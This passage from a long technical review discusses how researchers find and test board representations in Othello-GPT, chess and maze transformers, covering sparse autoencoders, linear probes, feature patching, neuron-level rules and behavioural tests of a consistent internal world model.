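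Another answer is to compare equally powerful maps on trained and untrained networks. Sutter and colleagues found that a perfect match required less complex maps as Pythia models trained. Training therefore makes the algorithm's variables easier to find, even if a sufficiently powerful map can find them in any network. The comparison is a useful baseline, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

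Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even rotations can fit spurious features, including through a neuron that plays no causal role in the model. Researchers can test for this by searching for a swap that the network should not support, such as one in which changing the subject's gender controls whether a later verb is plural. If the swap works, that is a reason to doubt the search method.

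## Finding board features with sparse autoencoders

Linear probes and distributed alignment search both require a researcher to choose a variable in advance. In Othello-GPT, linear probes failed to find the model's linear representation of the board with the labels "black" and "white", but later found it with "mine" and "yours". A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained only on activations, without labels. It learns a set of directions that can be combined to reconstruct those activations, so in principle it could have found "mine" and "yours" before anyone thought to probe for them.

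### How a sparse autoencoder works

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, describe the standard design, which has two steps:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b

The first line turns an activation x into a list f of m nonnegative feature strengths. The second rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions d, which have length 1, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Training sets W, b, c and all the directions. There are more features than numbers in the activation. For Othello-GPT, whose activations have 512 numbers, Karvonen and colleagues used 4,096 or 8,192 features.

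A common form of the training loss is:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises the total strength of the features. A larger λ leaves fewer features active. Researchers hope each active feature will then stand for one property, such as "there is a knight on f3", because only a few of the possible properties hold at any time.

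The loss doesn't refer to boards, however, and the features that minimize it may not be the ones a person would choose. Suppose two neighbouring discs usually have the same owner, and the network adds two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for each disc, when both are "mine". Separate features for the discs would need strengths of 1 each, a total of 2. A single feature pointing along the sum of the two directions would need a strength of only √2, or about 1.41. If the pair is common enough, the SAE lowers its loss by using a feature for the pair. It could then reconstruct these activations perfectly without using a feature for either disc alone.

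The penalty also makes features too weak. If a single feature should have strength s and the autoencoder gives it strength f, the loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = s − λ/2. Karvonen and colleagues found that this shrinkage left reconstructed Othello activations at about 0.80 of their proper size, compared with about 0.98 for chess.

They tested two methods, and both reduced shrinkage. A gated SAE determines whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is. Their own method, p-annealing, replaces each strength f in the penalty with fᵖ and lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training. When p is 1, one feature of strength 4 adds as much to the penalty as two of strength 2. When p is 0.2, the single feature adds 1.32 and the pair adds 2.30, so the penalty pushes the SAE more toward using few features and less toward weakening them.

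### The early count of 9 out of 180

An experiment in early 2024 gave a discouraging result. Researchers trained their own version of Othello-GPT, then trained linear probes and an SAE with 1,024 features on its layer 6 activations. They rated each direction by its AUROC, the probability that a random position with a given property scores higher on that direction than a random position without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

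Of the probes' 192 directions, 180 scored above 0.9. Only nine SAE features did, and all nine detected whether a square was empty. None reliably distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's, which requires tracking flips.

The network in this experiment had an error rate of about 5% on legal moves, compared with 0.01% for the original Othello-GPT. But another team reported very similar results on the original network, so the weaker network probably doesn't explain the low count. Changing the SAE's design and training it on an earlier layer raised the count from 9 to 33.

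A count like this tests whether single features match single squares, so it can miss a board that the SAE has divided up in some other way.

### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs each for Othello and chess, using layer 6 activations from the original Othello-GPT and from Karvonen's chess model. They then checked the features against a list of board properties for each game. The Othello list had "mine" and "yours" for each of the 64 squares, and the chess list had each of the 12 kinds of piece on each square.

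Their first score, **coverage**, treats a feature as "on" when its strength exceeds some fraction of its maximum. It measures how well the feature detects a property:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Each property receives the F1 score of the single feature that detects it best, and coverage is the average over all properties.

**Board reconstruction** measures how well the features together predict the board. In 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues labelled each feature with every board property that held at least 95% of the time when the feature was on. In another 1,000 games, they predicted that a property held whenever any feature with that label was on. The score is the average F1 of the predicted boards.

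A made-up example shows how far the two scores can differ. Suppose that E4 is "mine" in 40 of 100 positions, and that an SAE has these two features:

| Feature | Positions where it is on | E4 is "mine" in | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50 | 36 | 72% | 0.80 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 100% | 0.40 |

Feature A has 36 hits, 14 false alarms and 4 misses, so its F1 is 72/90, or 0.80. Coverage uses this score for E4. If the best feature for D3 scored 0.60, coverage of the two properties would be the average, 0.70.

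Board reconstruction excludes A because A's precision is below 95%, but it keeps B. B finds only a quarter of the cases, but if three more features each cover ten of the remaining 30 positions without false alarms, the four together identify E4 every time. An SAE with only these four features would score 0.40 on coverage and 1 on reconstruction for E4.

The best results for each game were:

| Method | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
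| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE on a network with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

(Another table in the same paper gives lower best scores for chess, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction.)

The gap between coverage and reconstruction resembles the example. The SAEs capture most of the board, but often with features for combinations of squares, such as a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3. The sparsity penalty would encourage such features for combinations that occur often. They also help explain the early count of nine, because that experiment looked only for single features that matched single squares.

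The random-weight baseline matters because the reconstruction method uses labelled games to choose among thousands of features. If this choice alone could produce a high score, the random network should have scored high too. Its low scores indicate that most of the board information comes from what the trained network computes.

The Othello coverage score probably makes the SAEs look worse than they are. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) report in *From States to Dynamics* that the scoring code ignores empty squares but still divides by all 192 combinations of square and state. Only 128 combinations can contribute, so the highest possible coverage is 128/192, or 0.667. If the published score of 0.52 comes from the same calculation, it is 78% of the maximum. The linear probe's 0.99 can't have come from that calculation, so the true gap between the methods is probably smaller than the table shows.

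In chess, many pieces stay on their starting squares early in a game, so the number of moves played reveals much of the board. Karvonen and colleagues therefore excluded pieces on their starting squares from scoring. An SAE on the first layer, where probes find very little board information, scored 0.01 on reconstruction under this rule and 0.52 with those pieces included.

#### Labels return in the evaluation

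SAE training uses no labels, but both scores depend on a list of properties that researchers wrote. A feature that tracks a useful pattern missing from the list adds nothing to either score. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

To find features outside the list, someone has to look at the positions that activate each feature and guess what those positions have in common. Karvonen and colleagues found one feature that responded to a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. Another responded to a knight on e2 when it was Black's turn and on e7 when it was White's. They suggest that this feature detects an opponent's knight one square in front of the opponent's back rank.

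The interpretable features generally followed "mine" and "yours" instead of fixed colours, even though the SAE received no information about players or turns. This supports the case for working without labels, but Nanda and colleagues had already found the pattern with probes, so the SAEs only confirmed it. The coverage and reconstruction scores can't distinguish "mine" from "white", because Karvonen and colleagues used only positions with White to move, where the two are always the same.

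The SAEs also did not beat the linear probe on any of 14 strategic properties of chess positions, even though the probe's low scores on such properties left room for improvement. For forks, in which one piece attacks several others, the probe's F1 was 0.68, while the best SAE scores were 0.38 for coverage and 0.13 for reconstruction.

### Are SAEs better than probes?

Two later studies reached nearly opposite conclusions about SAEs and linear probes, partly because they measured different things.

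Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) favour SAEs in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*. They trained an Othello-GPT, then trained SAEs on its layers from ten random starting points. In each run they took the top 50 features with an AUROC above 0.7 and counted which squares those features detected. In the resulting maps, corners and edges stood out in layer 1, and central squares and edges in layers 2 and 4.

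Du and colleagues also made maps for linear probes by counting, for each square, the MLP neurons whose weights resembled the probe's "mine" direction. These maps were more scattered than the SAE maps. They concluded that SAEs find more distinct and "disentangled" features, while probes mainly find features that help with classification.

The maps are weak evidence for that conclusion. One set counts SAE features and the other counts neurons that resemble a probe, so the difference may have little to do with the probes themselves. A method that can decode nearly every square would also be expected to produce an even spread across the board. Agreement across ten runs on which squares appear in the maps does not show that each SAE learned the same features.

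Du and colleagues also looked for features that detect stable discs, which can't flip again for the rest of the game. They found the most matches in layers 2 to 4, with an AUROC of up to 0.95. The highest scores were for corner squares. A disc in a corner can never flip, so a feature that only detects whether the corner is occupied would score just as well.

Du and colleagues' labelling rule also appears to count any edge disc next to a stable disc as stable, even if the two differ in colour. A black disc beside a white corner would qualify, although White could flip it by playing on its other side. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the features, which varied between runs, might reflect simpler edge and corner patterns. They didn't train a probe for stability, so the experiment can't show that SAEs detect it better than probes do.

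#### Reading and editing a chess board

In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) compared how well linear probes and SAEs read and change a chess network's representation of the board. They trained a 12-layer network on 94 million online games by humans and bots, then trained a separate SAE with 12,288 features on each layer. Linear probes on the raw activations classified squares with up to 95% accuracy. Probes on the SAEs' feature strengths reached at most 88%, and in the early layers they did no better than a probe on the network's input vectors.

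For the editing test, they tried to remove the piece that the network was about to move, as in Karvonen's edits. They then measured how much of the network's probability went to moves that were legal without that piece. They compared three ways to choose the direction of the edit:

- the weights of a linear probe trained on raw activations;
- the weights of a probe trained on SAE features, converted back into an activation by the SAE's decoder;
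- the average SAE features with the piece present minus the average without it.

The linear probe's edits put 88.8% of the probability on legal moves. The abstract reports a 41% success rate for the SAE-based edits, about the same as the 41.0% that the unedited network scores on this test. The SAE directions' small improvements were statistically significant only because the experiment included about 400,000 edits.

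| Study | Test of the SAE | Result with the SAE | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Du and colleagues | Maps of the squares that Othello features detect | Clear patterns by layer | More scattered maps of neurons resembling a probe |
| Davis and colleagues | Reading a chess board | 88% accuracy | 95% with a probe on raw activations |
| Davis and colleagues | Removing a chess piece | About 41% of probability on legal moves | 88.8% with a linear probe, 41.0% with no edit |

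These results are compatible, because a feature can respond to a recognisable pattern and still be a poor way to edit a single piece. Davis and colleagues' evidence is more relevant to someone who already knows which property to read or change, and it clearly favours linear probes.

The experiment provides weaker evidence about editing individual SAE features, because both of its SAE-based directions combine many features and it never switches a single feature on or off. Using a probe's weights as an edit is also risky, since the direction that reads a property from the model's activations may differ from the direction that changes it.

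The failure of the average difference is more puzzling. Because the decoder is linear, decoding the average difference gives the difference between the average rebuilt activations. If the SAE rebuilds activations well, this should be close to the difference between the average raw activations, the kind of direction that worked for player skill in Karvonen's chess model. Davis and colleagues didn't test the raw difference on pieces, so it is unclear whether the SAE lost the necessary information or average differences are a poor way to remove a piece.

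Davis and colleagues blame the training objective, which rewards reconstructing the activation with few active features, even if those features match chess pieces poorly. They doubt that information loss from sparsity is the main cause. But sparsity also affects how the SAE divides the board among features. Their SAEs used only about 14 features at a time, while a chess game starts with 32 pieces, so they couldn't give every piece on a crowded board its own active feature. A less sparse SAE might have produced more usable directions.

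#### Probing beyond board games

SAE-based probes have also given weak results outside chess. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared them with strong baselines on 113 datasets. According to Davis and colleagues' summary, SAE-based probes outperformed the baselines on only a small subset. Some earlier reports of an advantage may have come from weak baselines, such as probes that received only the maximum value of each activation across a whole text.

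One reason to expect this is that SAE features can't contain information that the activation lacks, and with plenty of labelled examples a linear probe can usually find a suitable direction on its own. SAEs are more likely to be useful when researchers lack labels or don't know what to look for, and comparisons on labelled datasets don't test that use.

### Detecting illegal moves

Cao and colleagues tested whether SAEs could help detect illegal moves from Othello-GPT's activations without training on examples of such moves. They inserted the illegal moves into randomly generated legal games, so the test concerns how the network reacts to illegal moves rather than how often it makes them.

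They distinguished three violations: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping any discs, and making a move that only the opponent could make. Their detector measures how far the activation z travels between one move and the next:

d = ‖z now − z before‖

Steps vary in length over the course of a game, so the detector first compares each step with the average for the same move number in legal games. It then compares the steps at a move and the three moves after it with those at the four moves before it. A drop in step length counts as a sign of an illegal move. The method needs legal games to set the averages, and it can't be applied to a move until three more have followed.

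| Method | AUROC for illegal moves |
| --- | --- |
| Step length in raw activations | 0.68 |
| Step length in the features of the best SAE | 0.75 |
| Linear probe trained on labelled illegal moves | 0.94 |

On raw activations, the detector worked best for moves that trapped no discs (0.76) and less well for moves on occupied squares (0.60). This may be because a legal move flips discs and so changes more of the internal board than a move that traps nothing.

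Cao and colleagues compared eight types of SAE. They chose versions with similar numbers of features active at a time (184 to 260) so that differences in sparsity would not dominate the results. Several types did better than the raw activations, and a gated SAE did best, scoring 0.75. They selected it on the same 500 games that produced this score, so its true advantage may be slightly smaller.

The gain shows that distances between lists of SAE features can reveal information that is partly hidden in distances between raw activations. The detector adds up changes across all 8,192 features, so the result doesn't identify a feature for any rule of Othello. Even with the best SAE, legal and illegal moves overlapped substantially. Cao and colleagues leave causal tests to future work, such as trying to push the network's activations towards a particular kind of illegal move.

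### Switching maze features on and off

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) edited individual features in transformers they had trained to solve mazes of up to 7 by 7 cells. Each input lists the open connections between neighbouring cells in random order, with a semicolon after each, followed by the start and the target. The transformer must then produce the path one cell at a time. The mazes have no loops, so each has only one solution.

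Unlike an Othello move list, this input gives the whole layout of the maze, so finding a particular connection in a network's activations is unsurprising. The questions to answer are how the network arranges the connections internally and whether it uses that arrangement to find the path.

Spies and colleagues studied two six-layer networks, Stan, which solved 96.6% of mazes, and Terry, which solved 94.3%. The networks differed mainly in how they represented each token's position. Stan learned a separate vector for every position, while Terry used rotary encoding, which builds position into the attention calculation.

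In both networks, attention heads in the first layer gathered information about the two cells of a connection at the semicolon that followed it. Spies and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream just after this layer. They first looked for connection features by comparing mazes with and without a given connection. This didn't always work, because adding a connection can change the solution and so also activate features for the path.

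Spies and colleagues then trained decision trees to predict each connection from the SAE features and checked which features the trees used. In Terry, one feature represented each connection. In Stan, each connection involved two features, one specific to the connection and one that responded to semicolons more generally. An edit along a single probe direction would disturb both of Stan's features. They suggest that this is why earlier attempts to edit such networks with probes failed.

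The researchers present SAEs as better suited than probes to finding world models because SAEs make no assumptions about a world model's form. This is true of SAE training, but the decision trees used a label for every connection, so the researchers still had to know what they wanted to find.

The researchers checked the features with a form of activation patching. They replaced a first-layer head's output at a semicolon with its average from mazes without a given connection, then measured the change in the SAE features. The features for that connection changed when they patched the heads that appeared to write it. In Stan, the directions these heads write also closely matched the SAE's directions, after accounting for the general semicolon feature. The attention heads and the SAE are separate sources of evidence, so their agreement makes it less likely that the features are an accident of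 SAE training.

Spies and colleagues then edited the features at the semicolons and let the networks solve the maze. They tested each connection on 200 examples. They added a connection by setting its feature to the highest value found in a small dataset, and removed one by setting its feature to zero. The edits changed the networks' paths as though the maze had changed, but adding connections worked better than removing them.

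The networks could also handle more connections than any maze in their training had contained, but only when the researchers added the extra ones by switching on features. The networks failed when the researchers listed the same connections in the input. The later layers could evidently use a larger map than the network could build from a longer input, which a test of behaviour alone would not have shown.

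### What patching adds to a feature's name

A name for a feature is a guess based on when the feature is active. Patching tests that guess by changing the feature's strength to its value in another run:

x′ = x + (f in the other run − f in this run) d

Here f is the strength of one feature and d is its direction.

Suppose such a test is applied to the Othello game that begins "E3, D3", where one feature seems to mean "D4 is yours" and another "D4 is mine". If those labels are right, switching the first off and the second on should remove C4 from the network's predicted moves and add D2 and D6. A feature that really meant "C4 is legal" might be active in many of the same positions and be mislabeled "D4 is yours". Switching it off would remove C4 but would not explain why D2 and D6 appeared. Coverage and AUROC cannot distinguish these two kinds of feature because they measure only when a feature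 is active.

The difficulty is that an SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly. It leaves an error:

e = x − x̂

Researchers can discard the autoencoder's reconstruction error by replacing the network's original activation with the rebuilt one. But this changes the network's predictions even without an edit. In Davis and colleagues' chess network, it raised the prediction loss by 0.25 on average. If they used natural logarithms, as is usual, the network gave the correct next token about 22% less probability on average.

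Replacing an activation with an SAE's reconstruction raises the network's loss, but the standard score can make this damage look minor. The score compares that increase with the increase from setting the activation to all zeros, which ruins the network's predictions. Davis and colleagues' SAEs raised the loss by 0.25 and still scored 0.95 out of 1, because zeroing the activation raised it by roughly 5.

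The patching formula above avoids this damage because it changes one feature and leaves the error in place. But the error may contain information about the same property. The rebuilt chess activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the originals. At that similarity, the error is at least 24% as long as the activation, easily large enough to contain information about a square. If switching off "D4 is yours" has no effect, the network may still be getting the state of D4 from the error or from another feature.

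The maze results suggest that reconstruction error isn't the only obstacle. Replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions did not affect the maze networks' behaviour, yet removing a connection was still harder than adding one. Spies and colleagues edited only the semicolon positions, so the tokens for the two connected cells remained in the input. Later attention heads may have recovered the connection from these cell tokens, much as Othello-GPT's later layers restored a disc that Li and colleagues had flipped at only one layer.

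## How the network computes and uses the board

The direction that a linear probe finds is also a starting point for tracing how Othello-GPT works out the board. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the score of a linear probe splits exactly into one part for the starting vector and one for each addition by a head or neuron:

w · x = w · start + w · (output of each head) + w · (output of each neuron)

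Suppose the score for "D4 is yours" is 3.0. The starting vector might contribute 0.2, the attention heads 0.8, one MLP neuron 2.5 and the other neurons −0.5. The single neuron contributes the most, so it is the obvious component to examine next.

Researchers can divide these parts further. A neuron always writes the same vector u, multiplied by its activation a, so it contributes a(w · u). The value of w · u can be calculated from the network's weights, without running the network on any games. An attention head combines information from several positions, so its contribution can be divided by position to show which earlier moves supplied the information.

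A large contribution doesn't prove that a component matters to the network, because the direction that works best for a probe reading a property can differ from the one the network writes along. Researchers therefore also test the components they find, for example by ablating a neuron (setting its activation to zero).

### Which squares are empty

Nanda and colleagues used this decomposition to explain how Othello-GPT tells empty squares from occupied ones. A disc never leaves the board, so the first-layer heads only have to copy each earlier move to the current position. For each of the 60 possible moves, they passed the move's vector through the weights that each head uses for copying and called the result "played". They then compared it with the probe's "empty" direction for the same square. The best-matching heads had an average cosine similarity of −0.86, which means the two directions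 are nearly opposite. Two random vectors of 512 numbers would rarely have a similarity beyond ±0.15.

They also took 4,569 partial games that contained a chosen move, such as A4, and replaced that move with another legal one. Some first-layer heads responded to the change only when one player had made the move, and others only when the other player had. These heads attend to every second move, which is consistent with a network that labels discs "mine" and "yours". Hazineh and colleagues also found both kinds of head, as well as heads that attend only to the first move or only to the latest.

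### Who owns each disc

Flips make ownership much harder to compute. Othello-GPT can't track a whole game as a person would, by starting from the board after the previous move and turning over the outflanked discs. Each layer can read only what earlier layers computed at previous positions, so if the network finishes the board for one move at layer 6, it can't use that board for the next move before layer 7. Updating the board move by move would take about one layer per move, for up to 60 moves, and Othello-GPT has eight layers.

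That makes the "flipped" direction puzzling. Nanda and colleagues' probes and edits indicate that the network records which discs the latest move flipped and uses that record. Flips help determine who owns a disc, because its owner is whoever last flipped it. But to compute which discs a move flips, the network already needs information about who owned them.

He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, traced part of this computation in a smaller Othello network. It had six layers and 1.2 million parameters, compared with Othello-GPT's 25 million. They trained a sparse dictionary on the output of every attention layer and MLP, so that each feature belongs to the component that produced it. They then split the strength of one feature into contributions from features in earlier layers.

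For attention heads, the split is a simple sum once the attention weights are fixed. MLP neurons are nonlinear, but each one's output is its input z multiplied by a gate g(z) that depends on z. He and colleagues kept the gate at its value in the actual run and divided z among the earlier features:

contribution of feature k = (part of z from k) × g(z) × (neuron's effect on the chosen feature)

In one game, the last three moves lay in a line, with White's on either side of Black's, so the black disc flipped. Three features from the first attention layer, one for each move, contributed most to a feature in the second layer's MLP. The MLP combined them to represent the flip.

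The third attention layer then gathered information about the surrounding squares. One head copied information from White's previous move, where the ownership labels were already correct for White. Another head took information from Black's latest move and reversed the labels, since discs that are "mine" for one player are "yours" for the other. This lets the network combine boards seen from both sides without storing the colours.

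He and colleagues compared the method, which avoids patching, with patching on 180 MLP features. The two methods' lists of the five most important contributors had an overlap of 0.68, or about four contributors in common. The account of the example is incomplete, because the three main contributors to the third-layer feature supplied only a small share of its strength. The rest came from many other features with similar meanings. He and colleagues present these circuits as examples from particular inputs and make no claim about the network in general.

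#### A rule that guesses

In 2024, a team that was reverse-engineering the original Othello-GPT traced a cruder rule:

If A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours".

One neuron in the second layer writes this update. A first-layer neuron suppresses it when B4 is empty, and three first-layer attention heads switch off that suppression if B4 appears earlier in the list of moves.

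The rule amounts to a guess that the disc on A4 has trapped the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. It is wrong if the move was legal because of a line in another direction and the discs on B4 and C4 were not flipped. Othello-GPT usually still computes the correct board then, but it takes more layers. The neuron's rule also applies only to these squares, not to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

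The team found that the decoded state of a square often switches back and forth across the early and middle layers, as it would if many fallible rules each contributed to it. Their best guess was that Othello-GPT computes the board with a "bag of heuristics", a large set of independent local rules. They couldn't rule out that it also learned a single compact algorithm.

### From the board to legal moves

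The rules in the later layers are more exact. Each line of discs that can make a move legal is a separate pattern, such as C4 empty, D4 "yours" and E4 "mine". An 8 by 8 board has 1,036 such patterns.

The 2024 team treated each MLP neuron as a detector that is on when its activation exceeds a threshold. They compared when it was on, across 60,000 boards, with the patterns that make one particular move legal. For 610 neurons, the F1 score was above 0.99. Such neurons in the fifth, sixth and seventh layers covered 75.2% of the patterns, and the figure rose to 90.6% when the team lowered the threshold to 0.9 and included other neurons. (The total of 1,036 includes 76 patterns for the four central squares, where no one can ever play. If the team used that total, the neurons cover about 81% and 98% of the patterns that can occur.)

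Ablating one of these neurons in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average and raised the probability of other squares by 0.03%. In the last layer, ablation raised the probability of the neuron's move by 15%, so the neurons there suppress their moves. The team suggests that this evens out the probabilities, since a network trained on random games should give every legal move the same probability.

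#### Neurons as decision trees

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from at most four yes-or-no questions, each depending on the answers before it. The questions could be about the state of any square, the latest move or the discs it flipped. Each path through the tree that ends in a high activation gives a rule such as "C4 is empty AND D4 is yours AND E4 is mine", and the whole tree can be written as these rules joined by OR.

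Singh and colleagues scored the trees by R², the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that its tree explains. In the sixth layer, the trees for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%, had an R² above 0.7. Weighted sums of the same facts did worse, as did another method for learning rules. Some of the remaining neurons may follow rules too long for these trees. For instance, trapping three discs involves five squares, and a tree with four questions can't check them all.

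A tree could fit a neuron well but miss the part of its activation that the rest of the network uses. Singh and colleagues therefore replaced the activations of the well-explained neurons in whole layers with the outputs of their trees, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the same neurons, or fixing them at their average activations, sharply reduced accuracy, especially in the sixth and seventh layers.

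They also tested individual rules. For each playable square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They ablated the neurons that their trees linked to one pattern, then measured the effect in positions where only that pattern held and in positions where only the other did.

| Squares | Effect on the legal move | Target pattern | Other pattern |
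| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 60 | Average fall in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| All 60 | Fell below 10% of its original probability | 28.7% | 9.4% |
| 48 outside the middle 4 by 4 | Average fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| 48 outside the middle 4 by 4 | Fell below 10% of its original probability | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| 48 outside the middle 4 by 4 | Fell below 1% of its original probability | 7.7% | 0.76% |

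The neurons clearly affect the network's predictions more for the patterns in their rules than for other patterns. The effect is roughly five to ten times stronger, as the abstract reports, only for the outer squares and on the strictest measures. The average fall in the move's probability was about twice as large. Even on the outer squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of the target positions. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network also predicts these moves in other ways, which their trees miss.

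Several researchers have moved to a 6 by 6 board, where a much smaller network is enough. *I trained OthelloGPT-small, a 600k param model that predicts legal next moves* reports 99.3% accuracy. In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) trained another network on this board and replaced its MLPs with transcoders, sparse dictionaries that learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. Decision trees matched 58.1% of the features in the first layer with an F1 score above 0.99, but only 1.8% in the sixth and last layer.

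This decline seems to contradict Singh and colleagues, who found the clearest rules late in the network. The studies differ in the network, the board, the units they describe and how exact a match they require, so the two trends aren't directly comparable. Zhang also found that 13% to 20% of features depended on something missing from the hand-written list of game properties. A late feature may therefore score low because the list is incomplete.

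### Legal moves before the full board

If Othello-GPT first computes the board and then reads the legal moves from it, the board should be complete at an earlier layer than the moves. To check this, Nanda and colleagues applied linear probes to every layer and recorded the first layer where the probes got all 64 squares right. They also applied the network's final scoring step to every layer and recorded the first layer where the top N moves were exactly the N legal ones.

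From about move 30, the network sometimes ranked the moves correctly before a probe could read the whole board correctly, and this happened more often as the game went on. This is partly because reading the whole board is a stricter test. A probe with 99.6% accuracy per square and independent errors would get every square right only 77% of the time. Ranking the moves also requires less information late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. If all of them are legal, a network that represents only which squares are empty can rank the moves perfectly.

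Nanda and colleagues also loosened the criterion for counting the board as computed, requiring only 90% of the squares, or only the squares needed to make each legal move playable. In some late positions, the network still computed the legal moves before the board met these looser criteria. The researchers suggest that the network has a simpler circuit for the endgame, which might check whether a square is empty and whether it is surrounded by the current player's discs or lies on the edge.

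The 2024 team found neurons that would help with this kind of shortcut. These "clock neurons" respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, whatever the moves were. That count helps predict which moves are legal. For example, no one can play in a corner in the first few moves, but corners are often legal near the end.

The edits after move 30 still changed the network's predicted moves almost as the rules require, so the network uses the board even in the endgame. Nanda and colleagues therefore propose that several circuits work side by side. Alternatively, they suggest, early layers may make a rough prediction that later layers refine using the board. Reading moves from an early layer can't distinguish these hypotheses, because it shows that a good guess is available there but not whether the final prediction depends on it.

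Whatever the mechanism is, it works less well near the end of the game. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves grows over the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. The network's top choice can still be legal almost every time.

### Attention as a graph of moves

Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, looked for structure in the connections between moves rather than in the state of the squares. In one of their examples, White's second move was possible only because of how each player's first move had changed the discs. A causal graph would have an arrow from each of those first moves to White's second move.

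They compare two equations:

Z = AV

X = (I − G)⁻¹U

The first equation describes an attention head, which multiplies the information V at each position by its attention weights A. The second describes a simple causal model. G holds the direct effect of each event on later ones, U holds independent outside influences, and (I − G)⁻¹ adds up the effects along every chain of events. In both equations, earlier items can affect later ones but not the reverse. Rohekar and colleagues therefore treat the last layer's rescaled attention weights as (I − G)⁻¹ and use statistical tests to recover which moves depend directly on which others.

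The tests also give a confidence score, which is high when dependent and independent pairs of moves are easy to tell apart. The researchers calculated it for the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games and for a chess network trained on human games, using random legal games for both. Each network was more likely to choose a legal move when the score was high. In Othello, the difference was statistically significant for lists of 15 to 22 moves. Raw attention weights gave a significant difference at only one of the lengths tested.

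This is weak evidence for a causal world model. An unfamiliar position could both blur the attention pattern and lead to an illegal move, without either causing the other. In a further experiment, removing high-scoring heads did more damage than removing low-scoring ones, but this doesn't show that the high-scoring heads matter because of the graph. The equations also treat the information at different positions as independent, although seven earlier layers have mixed it. And a graph of moves doesn't specify who owns a square such as D4, so even a correct graph wouldn't be a world model in the sense of an internal board.

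### A world model or a bag of heuristics?

The local rules are evidence against a world model if a world model must be a compact description of the game, as in Mitchell's stricter definition. A programmer would write one rule for flipping discs and apply it to every square. Othello-GPT seems to have hundreds of rules for particular squares, some of which are usually but not always right, and the neuron that responds to A4 does not detect the same pattern one row down.

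The reply is that an eight-layer network has to check all the squares at once, so it needs separate neurons for separate squares whatever algorithm it follows. An ordinary computer running a short program that finds legal moves also performs a long series of small checks, and someone who saw only those checks might not notice the loop that generated them.

This reply works well for the later layers. The patterns their neurons detect are the rules of Othello written out line by line, so a network that detected them all without error would be applying the rules exactly. The reply works less well for the early layers, where a rule such as the one for A4 is rightly called a heuristic because it uses which squares are occupied to predict who owns them.

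The network can compute the board with fallible rules and still have a single representation of it, provided that the rules write to the same place and later neurons read from it. Edits to the board support this. Adding one direction to the activations to edit one disc changes the network's predictions for all the moves that depend on that disc, even on boards that no game can reach. Rules that go straight from lists of moves to legal moves couldn't explain this.

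Singh and colleagues looked for a second copy of the board by removing the probe's directions from the activations and training a new linear probe on what remained. The new probe was 33% accurate, compared with 99.4% for the original, and they conclude that the linear representation is unique. But always answering "empty" should score higher than 33%, so the new probe may not have trained properly, and the result is at best mild support for a single shared board.

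Othello-GPT's mistakes would be a better test of whether its rules share one board or work independently. Suppose that after "E3, D3" the network wrongly computes that D4 is black. If its rules share one board, it should drop C4 from its predicted moves and add both D2 and D6. If they work independently, it might add D2 and keep C4, even though no single colour of D4 makes both moves legal. Researchers could collect positions where the network errs and check whether one wrong board explains all its predicted moves, and whether a probe decodes that same board.

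The 2024 team proposed studying the errors to see whether they occur in rare cases that the heuristics handle badly. That alone wouldn't show whether the network uses a shared board, because faulty rules would cause errors either way. Checking whether the wrong moves are consistent with one another would distinguish the two cases.

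## Testing whether behaviour follows one consistent state

Researchers can also test whether a network uses one consistent board without looking inside it, by comparing its predictions after different lists of moves. If it does, it should allow the same continuations after two lists that lead to the same board, and different continuations after two lists that lead to different boards. Several networks that almost always predict legal moves fail this test, including some whose hidden state a probe decodes with over 90% accuracy.

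### Why legal moves are weak evidence

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example that resembles Connect Four. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each of which holds 1,000 discs, until the grid is full. A move is legal if its column has room. A model that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the grid, yet it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states.

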